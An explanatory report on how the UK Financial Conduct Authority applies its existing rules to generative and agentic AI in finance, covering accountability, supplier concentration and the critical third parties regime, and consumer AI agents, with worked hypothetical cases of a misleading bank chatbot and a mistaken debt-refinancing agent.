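# The UK Financial Conduct Authority on agentic and general-purpose AI in finance

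## What does the FCA regulate, and how did it say its existing rules apply to AI?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how banks, insurers, lenders, payment companies, investment managers and advisers in the UK treat their customers and trade in markets. It can fine firms and ban individuals who break its rules. Parliament gave it one strategic objective, to ensure that the relevant markets function well, and three operational ones: to protect consumers, to protect the integrity of the financial system and to promote competition in consumers' interests. It also has a secondary objective, to help the UK economy compete and grow, which it has repeatedly cited to explain why it wants no special rules for AI.

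The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, while the Bank itself oversees the stability of the whole financial system. A large bank that uses AI to decide on loans therefore answers to the PRA for the losses a bad model could cause the bank, and to the FCA for how the model affects borrowers. Neither body regulates AI as such, and a company that builds models but sells no financial services will usually fall outside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary Parliament has drawn around activities that need authorisation.

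Financial firms have long used AI to detect fraud, trade and score loan applications. Those systems mostly return a number, or a yes or no. Generative AI produces new material, such as text, images or computer code, in response to a request in ordinary language. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task and was not built specifically for finance. These products rest on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Other companies can also build on these models, so a bank's assistant and a travel agent's may use the same one.

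Agentic AI plans and takes actions, such as making a payment, as well as giving information. In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech to firms in an FCA testing programme, Sheldon Mills (2026) described three kinds of AI in order of increasing autonomy. Assistive tools explain a product or fill in a form, advisory tools recommend a switch or a refinancing, and autonomous agents move money or negotiate a renewal within limits set by the customer. Mills described assistive tools as present, advisory tools as emerging and autonomous agents as "coming into view".

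### The AI Update of April 2024

The UK government decided against a general AI law and instead wrote five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. According to Travers Smith's *The FCA and Bank of England's "strategic approach" to AI*, the government then asked several regulators to publish their approach by the end of April 2024. The FCA responded on 22 April with its *AI Update*, the first full statement of its position. The Bank and the PRA wrote to ministers with their own response the same day.

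The FCA said its rules do not usually require or forbid any particular technology. It argued that many of the risks of AI are not unique to AI, so existing rules on bad advice, weak controls or unfair treatment also apply when AI causes these problems. It added that rules about outcomes stay relevant longer than detailed prescriptions and leave firms free to try new things. The FCA then matched its own rules, along with some law that other bodies enforce, to each of the government's five principles.

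| Government's principle | FCA rules that match it | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security, robustness | Duties of skill, care and risk management; minimum conditions for authorisation; systems and controls; operational resilience; outsourcing | – |
| Fairness | Consumer Duty; duties on conflicts of interest and suitable advice; guidance on vulnerable customers | Data protection law; Equality Act 2010 |
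| Transparency and explainability | Consumer Duty (good faith, consumer understanding); duty to communicate clearly | Data protection law: notice of automated decisions and the logic involved |
| Accountability and governance | Governance rules; Senior Managers Regime; the board's yearly Consumer Duty assessment | – |
| Contestability and redress | Complaints rules; Financial Ombudsman Service; redress and compensation schemes | Data protection law: limits on wholly automated decisions |

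The match is uneven. Accountability fits closely, because the FCA already had detailed rules on who answers for what. Transparency fits loosely, and the FCA conceded that its framework "does not specifically address" the explainability of AI systems. The Consumer Duty obliges a lender to give customers the information they need for a good decision. An account of how a model reached its verdict on one applicant is something else, and the nearest thing to a right to it lies in data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces. (Parliament has since loosened that law's limits on automated decisions, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.)

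The law firm BCLP complained at the time that the paper failed "to materially advance our practical understanding" of the FCA's approach. That seems fair, because a firm could use the table above to find the relevant chapter of the rulebook but not to work out how much testing was enough. In the foreword, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, wrote that the speed, scale and complexity of AI might call for different approaches to risk management and governance inside firms. She added, "Regulation will have to adapt as well."

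### The rules that carry the weight

Most of what the FCA has said about AI since then leans on a few sets of rules.

The Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for products closed to new customers. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including, in some circumstances, people who are not their direct clients. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. Their products must meet the needs of the people they target and offer fair value, and firms must provide communications that customers can use and adequate support after the sale. Firms are held to the standard reasonably expected of a prudent firm, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. The FCA has said that a firm whose AI embeds or amplifies bias, leaving some groups worse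 off, might not be acting in good faith unless it can objectively justify the difference. At least once a year, a firm's board must review an assessment, with data, of whether customers are getting good outcomes, and must set out a plan where they are not.

The Senior Managers Regime applies to named people in a firm, rather than to the firm itself as the Duty does. Every senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities setting out what they are in charge of, and must take reasonable steps to ensure effective control of that part of the business. If something goes wrong there, the burden is on the regulator to show that the manager fell short of what someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to do. In banks, insurers and the larger FCA-only firms, the chief operations function is normally responsible for technology and the chief risk function for the overall system of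 risk controls. These firms must also ensure that every activity and business area has a senior manager with overall responsibility for it. Any use of AI therefore falls within a senior manager's remit, even if their job description does not mention AI. In 2022, the FCA and the Bank asked whether firms should have a dedicated senior manager for AI. Respondents thought the existing structure was sufficient, and the FCA has not created the role.

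The operational resilience rules require the firms they cover to identify their important business services, meaning those whose failure could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the firm's soundness or the orderly working of markets. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could accept, and must be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. If a bank's payments depend on an AI fraud filter, the bank must take the filter into account. Under the outsourcing rules, a firm that hands a critical function to a supplier must take reasonable steps to avoid undue operational risk. The firm remains responsible for complying with the FCA's rules when it uses AI, whoever made the model. A separate regime for critical third parties, still a proposal in April 2024, applies directly to suppliers, but only those that the Treasury designates.

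### One case: a chatbot that misleads

Suppose a high-street bank buys access to a language model, connects it to its product documents and puts it on its website as a chatbot. A customer asks whether she can withdraw money early from a two-year savings account, and the chatbot tells her she can, free of charge. She pays in £10,000 at 4%, needs the money back after eight months, and learns that the terms impose a charge of 180 days' interest, about £197.

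Under the Consumer Duty, the bank has given her information that led her to a worse decision. It could argue that a single wrong answer among millions does not make it an imprudent firm, but it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since language models are well known to state falsehoods fluently. Much would then depend on whether the bank had tested the chatbot on questions about charges, whether anyone had read samples of the conversations, and how quickly it corrected the error and looked for other customers who had received the same answer.

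The same questions apply to the bank's senior managers, including at least the head of operations, who runs the technology, and the executive in charge of savings, whose customers it misled. The FCA could ask each of them for evidence that they took reasonable steps. If each had assumed that the other was checking the answers, the bank would have a further problem, because the governance rules require well-defined lines of responsibility.

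The rules reach the chatbot's supplier only through the bank. If the chatbot counts as a critical function, the outsourcing rules apply in full; if not, the general duties of care and risk management still apply. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), a legal commentary, said enforcement over AI was likely to come from failures to meet existing obligations of this kind, and listed thorough due diligence on outside providers as one way to reduce the risk. The operational resilience rules would matter if the supplier's service went down and customers had no other way to reach the bank. They are less useful when a chatbot is running normally but giving wrong answers, because that is not a disruption.

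The customer does not need to know anything about models to complain to the bank, which must handle her complaint fairly and promptly. If its answer does not satisfy her, she can go free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award redress. Whether the bank gets any of the £197 back from its supplier depends on their contract.

### The position in 2025

In the second half of 2025 the FCA restated this position on a web page, *AI and the FCA*, in a sentence that commentators have quoted ever since: "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." The FCA said that its existing frameworks mitigate many of the risks, and that this approach was the best way to support growth and competitiveness because the technology was moving so fast. Rusu and a colleague, David Geale, defended the same position before the House of Commons Treasury Committee that October.

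Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, gave fuller reasons at the *Financial Times* Global Banking Summit in December. According to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025), Rathi said that the frontier of the technology was moving "every three to six months", pointed to the European Union's pause of parts of its AI Act as a warning about detailed rules, and argued that a country with weak productivity needed its firms to adopt new tools quickly. The speed of change is a good argument against detailed rules on how to build a model, but a weaker one against specific rules in general. For instance, a requirement to record which version of a model answered which customer would not be out of date in six months.

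Rathi's best-known remark from that month is that the FCA would intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". It almost certainly comes from his interview with Patrick Jenkins at the summit, not from an FCA speech text or policy document. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) dates the remark to early December, links to the *Financial Times*, and quotes it beside the phrase about three to six months, which places it at the summit. GRIP's *Rathi's "mark II" agenda* dates the interview to 3 December 2025.

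Rathi's interview answer was about how readily the FCA would take enforcement action. It did not change the rules, so the bank in the example would still owe its customer a proper answer and a fair hearing, however small the sum. Starling Insights also quotes Rathi as promising that the FCA will not "come after you every time something goes wrong". A bank that found the chatbot's error, fixed it and paid people back could expect to hear little more from the regulator.

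### Reasonable steps when the model changes every week

Eight weeks later, in a speech on 28 January 2026, Mills raised a doubt about the framework from inside the FCA. The FCA's Board had asked Mills, who had spent seven years working on competition and the Consumer Duty, to review how AI might affect retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills said the FCA's frameworks came from a world in which systems updated occasionally, models behaved predictably and responsibility sat clearly within the firm. AI challenges all of this, Mills said, because models now update continuously, harm can spread in hours, and responsibility is shared among developers, data providers, hosts and regulated firms. Mills asked what a senior manager's "reasonable steps" look like when the model updates weekly and contains parts that the firm does not control.

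The chatbot shows why this is awkward. Suppose the head of operations approves it in January after a test on 5,000 questions, and the supplier changes the model in each of the next two weeks. By the end of March, the test results no longer describe the system in use. Sensible safeguards include insisting on a fixed version, rerunning the test after every change, sampling live conversations daily, and keeping a switch that transfers customers to human staff. Existing law allows all of these. But the first two depend on the supplier, which may offer no fixed version and give no notice of changes. The FCA itself had warned in 2024 that large technology companies might deal with financial firms on "take-it-or-leave-it" terms. On such terms, the manager can either monitor the chatbot's answers or do without the model.

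An advantage of the existing standard is that "reasonable" can take account of what a competent person in that job could have known and done at the time, so the standard can become stricter as testing tools improve, without anyone redrafting a rule. The disadvantage is that managers cannot be sure in advance what counts as reasonable. They find out after something has gone wrong, usually from an enforcement case, and a regulator that intervenes only in egregious failures will produce few such cases to learn from.

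Mills did not propose to replace the standard. The approach would stay outcomes-based, technology-neutral and proportionate, but the FCA "must explore now, not later" how its principles apply to fast-changing systems. That went further than the 2025 statements, which had presented the existing rules as enough, but it did not answer the question about weekly updates.

The FCA has since kept its principles and worked on how to apply them. The report from Mills's review, published in July 2026, found that full autonomy was unlikely to fit well with the current framework. In October the regulator issued examples of good and poor practice, which LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes as help in applying the existing rules. In late November it published a page of expectations on agentic AI. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported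 that the obligations still rest with the business and its senior managers.

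## What did the FCA say about relying on a few technology suppliers?

The FCA holds a firm responsible for an AI model even when another company built it. To meet that responsibility, the firm needs some way to check the model and an alternative if it fails. Both are harder to find when the same few companies supply most of the market. Regulators call this concentration risk, and it covers three problems that need different remedies.

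One is an outage. If a cloud company's data centres go down, every bank that runs its payments on them may have to stop taking payments at the same time, however well it maintains its own systems.

A shared model can also do harm when it is working normally. Suppose every lender wrongly turns down one good applicant in 20. The chance that three lenders all refuse the same good applicant is 1 in 8,000 if their models err independently, but 1 in 20 if they use the same model in the same way. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because they feed their models different data and set different cut-offs. Similarly, funds whose models respond to news in the same way can all sell the same bonds on the same afternoon.

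The remaining problem is market power. If firms cannot easily leave a supplier, it can raise its prices, change the product when it likes, or decline to explain how it tested the model.

### What the FCA said in 2024, and how the concern moved

In its April 2024 AI Update, the FCA's main answer to outages was the proposed regime for critical third parties. It also said it would survey firms' use of AI again, jointly with the Bank of England.

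The FCA published its fullest statement on market power the same day, in feedback statement FS24/1, which dealt more with data than with models. With a customer's permission, a large technology company can get her bank data through open banking, the system for sharing account information with other businesses, but her bank has no equivalent way to get the data that company holds from her searches, purchases and phone. Rathi discussed this imbalance in a speech that day. The FCA had not found significant harm from it, but thought competition could suffer as Big Tech companies expanded in finance. It planned to find out whether their data would be valuable to financial firms and, if so, to look at ways of sharing it.

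A bank that rents a language model has plenty of data about its customers, but it knows little about the model and has no good alternative to it. By July 2026 the concern had shifted towards this problem. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) expected AI to create "significant dependencies on suppliers who hold market power" over what firms need to operate. Mills listed cost, lock-in and sovereignty among the possible consequences, and asked whether smaller firms would get advanced models on fair terms. Large banks may fare better, because they can bargain with their data and their customers' trust. The FCA can do little about this alone, because the Competition and Markets Authority has the main powers over competition in technology markets. Mills wanted the two to work together.

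### What firms reported in 2024

The best early evidence on dependence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the report of that joint survey. The survey drew 118 responses, including 50 from UK banks, 19 from insurers and 18 from international banks. Three-quarters of the firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to within three years. Foundation models made up 17% of the AI uses that firms reported.

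Third parties supplied a third of those uses, about twice the share in 2022. The Bank and the FCA counted a use as third-party if an outside company did most of the work of developing or deploying it. The share was highest in human resources (65%) and in risk and compliance (64%).

The survey also asked each firm to name its top three suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data. The three most-named companies in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. These shares do not measure spending or how heavily a firm relied on a supplier. If every firm named three model providers, a 44% share would mean that each of the top three appeared on 44% of firms' lists on average. In 2022, the top three accounted for only 18% of mentions for models and 25% for data, while the cloud figure was somewhat higher than 73%.

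Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of their AI and 34% a complete one. The Bank of England attributed this largely to third-party models. Respondents ranked cybersecurity as the greatest danger to the whole financial system, followed by dependence on critical third parties and then common data or models. They expected dependence on third parties to grow the most.

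More reassuringly, only 2% of AI uses made decisions fully autonomously, although 55% involved some automated decision-making. Firms rated 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material, or very important to the business, compared with 16% of all AI uses. At that time, a failure at a model developer would mostly have interrupted work that firms considered minor.

### The picture in October 2026

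The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full set of questions. The regulators cautioned that the sample and scope had changed, which limits comparison with 2024.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
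| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems rated highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Highly material systems supplied by third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Top three cloud providers | 73% of providers named | 79% of cloud and compute relationships |

The fifth row matters most. In 2024, third-party systems were about as likely to be highly material as those built in-house. The 2026 figures imply that about 9.5% of third-party systems were highly material, against 5.4% of in-house ones. The highly material share of all systems fell because firms added many minor AI tools, but firms now buy most of their highly material systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the number of highly material systems also rose. However, ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so these percentages largely describe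 the heaviest users.

The rise from 73% to 79% in the last row is weaker evidence, since the later figure also includes computing capacity.

Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77% for the systems they had built. Wraight reports that 81% relied instead on suppliers' assurances and contracts, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual model checks to suppliers' models. A contract may let a bank sue its supplier, but the bank can't use it to check whether an update has made a model worse at spotting fraud. Dependence on critical third parties was a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expected it to be one over the next one to three years.

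Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives worldwide figures on which developers finance depends on. Among its industry respondents, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These add up to 183%, so the average respondent used nearly two of the four. But using two developers does not by itself give a firm a backup. A bank that uses one company's model for coding and another's for customer service would still have to rebuild and retest the customer service system if its supplier failed.

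### How the critical third parties regime works

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the regulators oversee a supplier directly once the Treasury has designated it as critical.

1. **Recommendation.** The Bank, the PRA or the FCA will usually propose a supplier to the Treasury. By law, the question is whether a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to essential activities, and how many firms use them and of what kind.
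2. **Consultation.** If the Treasury sees merit in the proposal, it writes to the supplier and opens a three-month period of engagement. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the whole process at around six months.
3. **Designation.** The Treasury names the supplier in regulations that set a start date. As JD Supra's *UK HMT Publishes Policy Paper on its Approach to Designation* explains, it designates a legal entity, even though the regime is concerned with that entity's services.
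4. **Oversight.** The three regulators jointly set and enforce rules for the supplier. According to HM Treasury (2024), they can also gather information and conduct investigations.
5. **Review.** The regulators periodically check whether the supplier still meets the criteria, and the Treasury can remove it from the list.

A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* likens to the high-level principles that bind financial firms. They cover integrity, skill and care, prudence, risk management, sound organisation and openness with the regulators. More detailed requirements apply to services whose failure could threaten the financial system. For these services, the supplier must manage risks from its own suppliers, test its ability to cope with disruption, report serious incidents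 and control changes. The duty to control changes is relevant to the difficulty Mills raised about models that change weekly, but only where the model is part of such a service.

Financial firms keep their existing duties, including due diligence and planning for a failure. From 2027, they will also have to report more about their suppliers to the regulators, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If the regulators ask for enough detail, those reports could show which services across the market use which models.

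### Nine designations, none of them mainly a model developer

The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until the first designations started on 13 July 2026. These covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, each through a European or UK subsidiary. The companies were designated because many firms rely on them, so one disruption could affect several firms or markets at once, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Rathi also said that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system," in a statement quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

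On 17 November the Treasury added five more: BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 UK (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, best known as an investment manager, also sells Aladdin, a platform other institutions use to run their investments. Bloomberg supplies market data, Broadridge processes trades, and Bottomline and Form3 provide payments technology. Form3 is tiny compared with Amazon, so its inclusion shows that a supplier's size matters less than which services would stop if it failed.

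None of the nine is mainly a developer of foundation models. Google's parent company makes Gemini, but the designated entity is its cloud business for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The July designations may still apply indirectly to some models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to foundation models through their clouds, including models from other developers. For example, a bank can use Claude through Amazon without signing a contract with Anthropic.

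How the regulators define the critical services determines whether they can oversee a model hosted in this way. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* quotes the Treasury's notes as limiting oversight to "the systemic services provided to the financial sector, not firms' wider operations". A model that screens payments for several large banks might fit that description, but the same model probably would not if the banks used it only to summarise meetings. Wraight's report of the November announcement gives only one example of a covered service, "certain technology platforms", which does not settle whether such a model is covered.

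Even if the regime covers hosted models, the duties rest on the cloud company. It would have to keep the service available, control changes and manage its dependence on the developer. But if the developer releases a version that is worse at reading loan applications, every bank using it would get poorer decisions, even if the cloud company hosts it without interruption.

### One model behind many firms

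Outages are the easiest of the three problems to oversee, because everyone notices when a service stops. Shared errors can stay hidden for months, because a lender sees its own refusals but cannot tell that four competitors turned down the same people for the same mistaken reason.

The regulators were looking into this before the first designations. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of the forum where the Bank and the FCA discuss AI with industry. One of the forum's workshops was studying reliance on a small number of AI providers, models and infrastructure. Its leads reported that firms could have "limited visibility over model design, performance changes and update schedules", which makes it hard for them to assess or control risks. Members also discussed whether the concentration of computing capacity and specialist expertise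 could limit firms' ability to respond in a crisis. If a major model failed, hundreds of firms might need the same spare capacity and engineers at once.

Mills thought the system-wide change was the most significant one for the FCA to monitor. Firms that share models, datasets and infrastructure can start to behave alike, Mills said, and a change in one widely used model can pass quickly through firms and markets. AI agents at different firms could also trigger reactions in one another. This route to systemic risk differs from the bank failures and loss of confidence that regulators usually have in mind. It can arise without any firm breaking a rule, which is awkward for a regulator that mostly supervises firms one at a time.

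Mills therefore recommended that the FCA monitor the whole system as well as supervise individual firms, and build AI tools to find patterns that no firm could see for itself. In the lending example, the FCA could compare refusals across lenders and look for applicants whom they all rejected without good reason. It could also give several firms' systems the same test cases and check whether they made the same mistakes. This seems a better remedy for shared errors than a resilience regime, but the FCA would need data on individual decisions, and people who could tell a shared mistake from a correct shared judgement, such as refusing a loan the applicant cannot afford.

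Nobody has yet measured how likely such herding is. Two banks that use the same foundation model may give it different instructions, add different data and have different staff check its answers, and each difference makes them less likely to err together. A supplier's update could still affect, at the same time, every customer that has not locked its version of the model.

### Should the Treasury designate model developers?

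In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. The Treasury has so far designated the cloud providers. It expects the list to remain small and describes this as a proportionate approach aimed at only the most systemic services. However, the law sets no maximum, and the Treasury can add names at any time. Linklaters counted 19 designated providers in July under the European Union's equivalent regime.

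The main argument for adding developers is about information. Most firms do not know their suppliers' models well, and a single bank is unlikely to get a large developer to explain its testing or give notice of an update. The regulators could require answers on behalf of all the banks at once. They could also set conditions for changes to the model and hear about serious incidents directly from the developer, without waiting for each bank to report its own part of the problem. The 2026 survey found that third parties now supply more than half of the AI systems that firms consider most important, which strengthens the case.

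The case for waiting depends on what would happen in an outage. DIGIT reports that firms in the 2026 survey most often used AI agents for coding and general productivity. Only 16% used agents for automated customer communications, and no more than 9% were using them, or planned to within a year, for any of the sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. If a leading developer went offline tomorrow, many bank employees would work more slowly, but most payments would probably still go through. The legal test is a threat to the stability of the financial system, and such an outage would hardly meet it. However, these figures cover only agents, and an AI fraud filter that every payment must pass through may not count as one.

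Designation would also help with some of the three problems more than others. It is well suited to outages. It would help with shared errors to the extent that the regulators used their powers over changes and testing, but the regime's requirements concern operational risk and resilience, and a resilient model can still give wrong answers. It would do almost nothing about prices or unfair contract terms. Each new designation also adds to the regulators' work and to the cost of oversight. The regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover that cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

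On present evidence, the Treasury is right not to designate developers simply because their models are popular. But keeping the list of designated suppliers short is a weak reason to leave out a developer if its model becomes essential to payments or lending at several large banks. The regulators could check for this by asking the biggest banks how long they could keep each important service running without a given model, and how long they would need to test a replacement. They should ask soon, because if the process takes the expected six months, a recommendation made in December 2026 would not lead to a designation until about June 2027.

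## What did the FCA say about AI agents that act for consumers?

The rules described so far assume that the AI belongs to a financial firm or one of its suppliers. A personal AI agent acts for the customer across all the companies the customer deals with, and its provider may not be a financial firm. A bank may therefore receive instructions from software it did not choose and cannot inspect.

### The statements of 2025

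In an interview for Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Rusu said agentic AI's new risks came mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace". An agent that misreads a savings rate can make thousands of bad transfers before anyone notices, where a person would make one. Rusu said the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty would apply, and expected early consumer products to reach the market "in earnest" at the start of 2026.

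NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters they were preparing trials with retail customers. Starling planned a tool that would set up standing orders and spending trackers on request, and Lloyds thought savings might one day move automatically into tax-free accounts with customers' prior consent. These plans were a big step for an industry that had reported almost no fully autonomous AI in 2024. But adoption has been slower than Rusu expected, and few firms in the October 2026 survey were using agents to start payments or planned to soon.

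Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, imagined a broader role for AI agents in *Agents of change*, an essay for the technology services company Kyndryl. Each consumer would have what Payne called an "AI financial proxy", which would shop for insurance, pay bills, spread savings across accounts and perhaps negotiate a mortgage rate. Banks would then be marketing to software. The essay also quotes others as saying that competition will "tick up" and that "the time to act is now". Payne repeated the FCA's position that AI needed no separate rules.

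The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the FCA works with the competition, data protection and communications regulators, asked for views on agentic AI that autumn. UK Finance, the banking trade body, replied in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that nobody could say who was responsible if a customer's agent made a decision that lost money. Banks must usually refund customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster, unless the customer was grossly negligent. UK Finance did not know whether using an agent affected that test. It wanted "know your agent" checks to establish an agent's identity and authority, and said technology companies had responsibilities to consumers too.

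Yet UK Finance also warned against "issuing premature agentic AI guidance". It preferred discussions with regulators, a review of some payments rules, and a review of whether the rules on financial advice could adapt. But it is hard to provide clarity without guidance. A large bank may learn from private discussions how the FCA would view its product, but those discussions do not help a customer, or a small competitor that took no part in them.

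The replies fed into the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a March discussion paper that did not set policy. The four regulators agreed that agents fall under existing law and that an organisation stays responsible for compliance however autonomous its system is. They also noted that an agent might compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at once, which would make the process hard for the user to follow. In April, the DRCF reported that firms wanted outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

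### Five roles for the customer

The Mills Review supplied such a scale in July 2026. Mills defined each level by what is left for the human to do.

| Human role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on request | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings accounts as the user refines the search |
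| Consultant | Takes the lead and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions for the person to authorise | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Carries out approved actions and logs them |

When the customer is an operator, the main danger is that they believe a wrong answer. When they are a collaborator or consultant, the danger is subtler: the AI's suggestions begin to work like advice, and the customer may stop challenging them. An approver still consents to each important step, while an observer has consented only to a set of limits, perhaps months earlier, and learns what the agent did from a log.

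Suppose a saver tells an agent to keep her money in the best-paying account but leave £1,000 available. It moves the rest into an account with 90 days' notice, and a week later her boiler breaks and the repair costs more than £1,000. The agent followed her instruction, but she never agreed to be without the money. Settling her complaint would require a record of what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what it told her. If one company supplied the model, another the app and a third the account, it may be unclear whom she should complain to. Mills did not expect every service to move all the way along the scale, and thought retail finance would probably automate routine, reversible tasks first.

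### What consumers told the FCA

For the review, the polling company Yonder asked a representative sample of 5,026 UK adults whether they would use each of three types of financial AI if it were available now. Mills reports that 36% would definitely or probably use AI that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations. The figure was 30% for AI that also took actions but asked permission each time, and 20% for AI that acted by itself on preset instructions or goals. Among people who already used AI, 28% would use the autonomous version.

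Sampling error in a sample that large is only about one percentage point. A bigger uncertainty is that people may not do what they said they would. Only 13% were willing to give AI tools real-time access to their financial information, and an agent could hardly manage someone's money without it. This suggests the 20% figure reflects interest in the idea more than readiness to sign up.

Around 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. But only about two in five people could correctly identify what protection they would have, and Mills found limited awareness that formal routes to redress would not apply. One focus group member wondered whether users would be protected, "or is it, kind of, you signed this secret waiver?" Someone who loses money on an authorised adviser's bad recommendation can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone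 who follows a chatbot's generally cannot.

Yonder also sorted respondents by their confidence with AI and their awareness of its limits. The largest group, 43%, were sceptics with little confidence or trust. Another 19% were confident and uncritical, and 7% had little confidence but tended to trust AI's answers. The last two groups are probably most at risk of harm, and disclaimers may do little to protect people who don't question what they read.

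### Better deals and faster money

The argument for agents is that many people do badly without them. Only 9% of UK adults receive financial advice in a year, and only 30% hold life or income protection insurance. According to Mills, savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If agents found them accounts paying one percentage point more, they would earn an extra £3 billion a year. An agent could also check every renewal date and fill in the forms, so customers could benefit even if they lacked financial knowledge or time.

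The argument is strongest for simple switching. Savings rates are easy to compare, and a customer can usually reverse a move to an easy-access account. But people were most interested in help with debt, pensions and investments, where a mistake may cost far more and take years to show. Debt advisers told the review that some clients had already received wrong information from general-purpose AI and had to be guided back to a safer course. Those clients had only asked questions, but an agent could have acted on the wrong answer.

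An agent's recommendations may also depend on who pays its provider. The DRCF warned that undisclosed partnerships could influence what an agent recommends, and a customer who has stopped comparing products is unlikely to notice. Some consumers may also benefit less than others. Nearly half of adults saw no benefit in using AI for everyday money management, and the 24% who said nothing would persuade them to use it were generally older and on lower incomes. Only 11% of AI users paid for a tool. Many of the people with the worst deals will stay on those deals if the better agents cost money.

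Mills described a future in which so many people delegate their finances to agents that money moves continuously between accounts as each agent optimises for its owner. In theory, this could change pricing and products in markets such as savings and insurance. For example, if 100,000 customers each have £20,000 at one bank and their agents all move the money to a rival with a slightly better rate, £2 billion could leave in a morning. Banks use deposits to fund loans that last for years, so they might respond with longer notice periods or lower rates on instant-access accounts. Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte told Reuters that agents reacting to the same signals could make bank runs more likely and faster.

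This scenario is still hypothetical and would require many consumers to delegate to agents, payment systems to accept those agents, and the agents to respond in similar ways. But savers' inertia now gives banks a stable source of funding, and agents that moved savers' money more readily would make that funding less stable even if they all worked properly.

### An illustration: replacing a card debt

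Suppose a customer owes £6,000 on a credit card at 24% interest and asks an agent to replace the debt with a cheaper loan. The agent finds a loan at 10%, applies for it and pays off the card, but misses that £4,000 of the card balance was interest-free for another year. The switch appeared to save her £840 over the year, but if the balances stayed the same, she would pay £600 in interest on the loan instead of £480 on the card, which is £120 more.

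The FCA has listed the kinds of activity that may need authorisation when an AI agent carries them out, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The table applies that list to this invented case. The last column is an inference from existing rules, because the FCA has not published a decision on a similar case.

| Step | Permission that may be needed | Who would probably answer for an error |
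|---|---|---|
| Reads her accounts | Account information services | The agent's provider if it misread the data; the card company if it sent wrong data |
| Compares loans and recommends one | Financial advice, here on debt; the rules on financial promotions may also apply | Whoever made the recommendation |
| Introduces her to the lender | Credit broking | The broker for the introduction; the lender for its own affordability check and explanation of the terms |
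| Pays off the card | Payment services | The agent's provider if it went beyond her instructions, though her bank may have to refund an unauthorised payment first |

In this case, the payment went to the right place for the right amount, and the lender offered a loan she could afford. The fault lies in the first two steps, so her complaint is against whoever read the account and recommended the swap. If her own bank provided the agent, the bank is responsible for both steps, and she can take the complaint to the ombudsman.

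With a general-purpose assistant, her position depends on how its developer built the service. If the developer passed each regulated step to an authorised partner, the account information company could say it sent the balance and interest rate it was asked for, and the broker could say it relied on them. Mills noted that financial companies describe their products in different data formats and have no universal machine-readable catalogue, so such a gap is quite plausible. If the developer carried out regulated steps itself without authorisation, it may have broken the law, but that would not give her access to the ombudsman.

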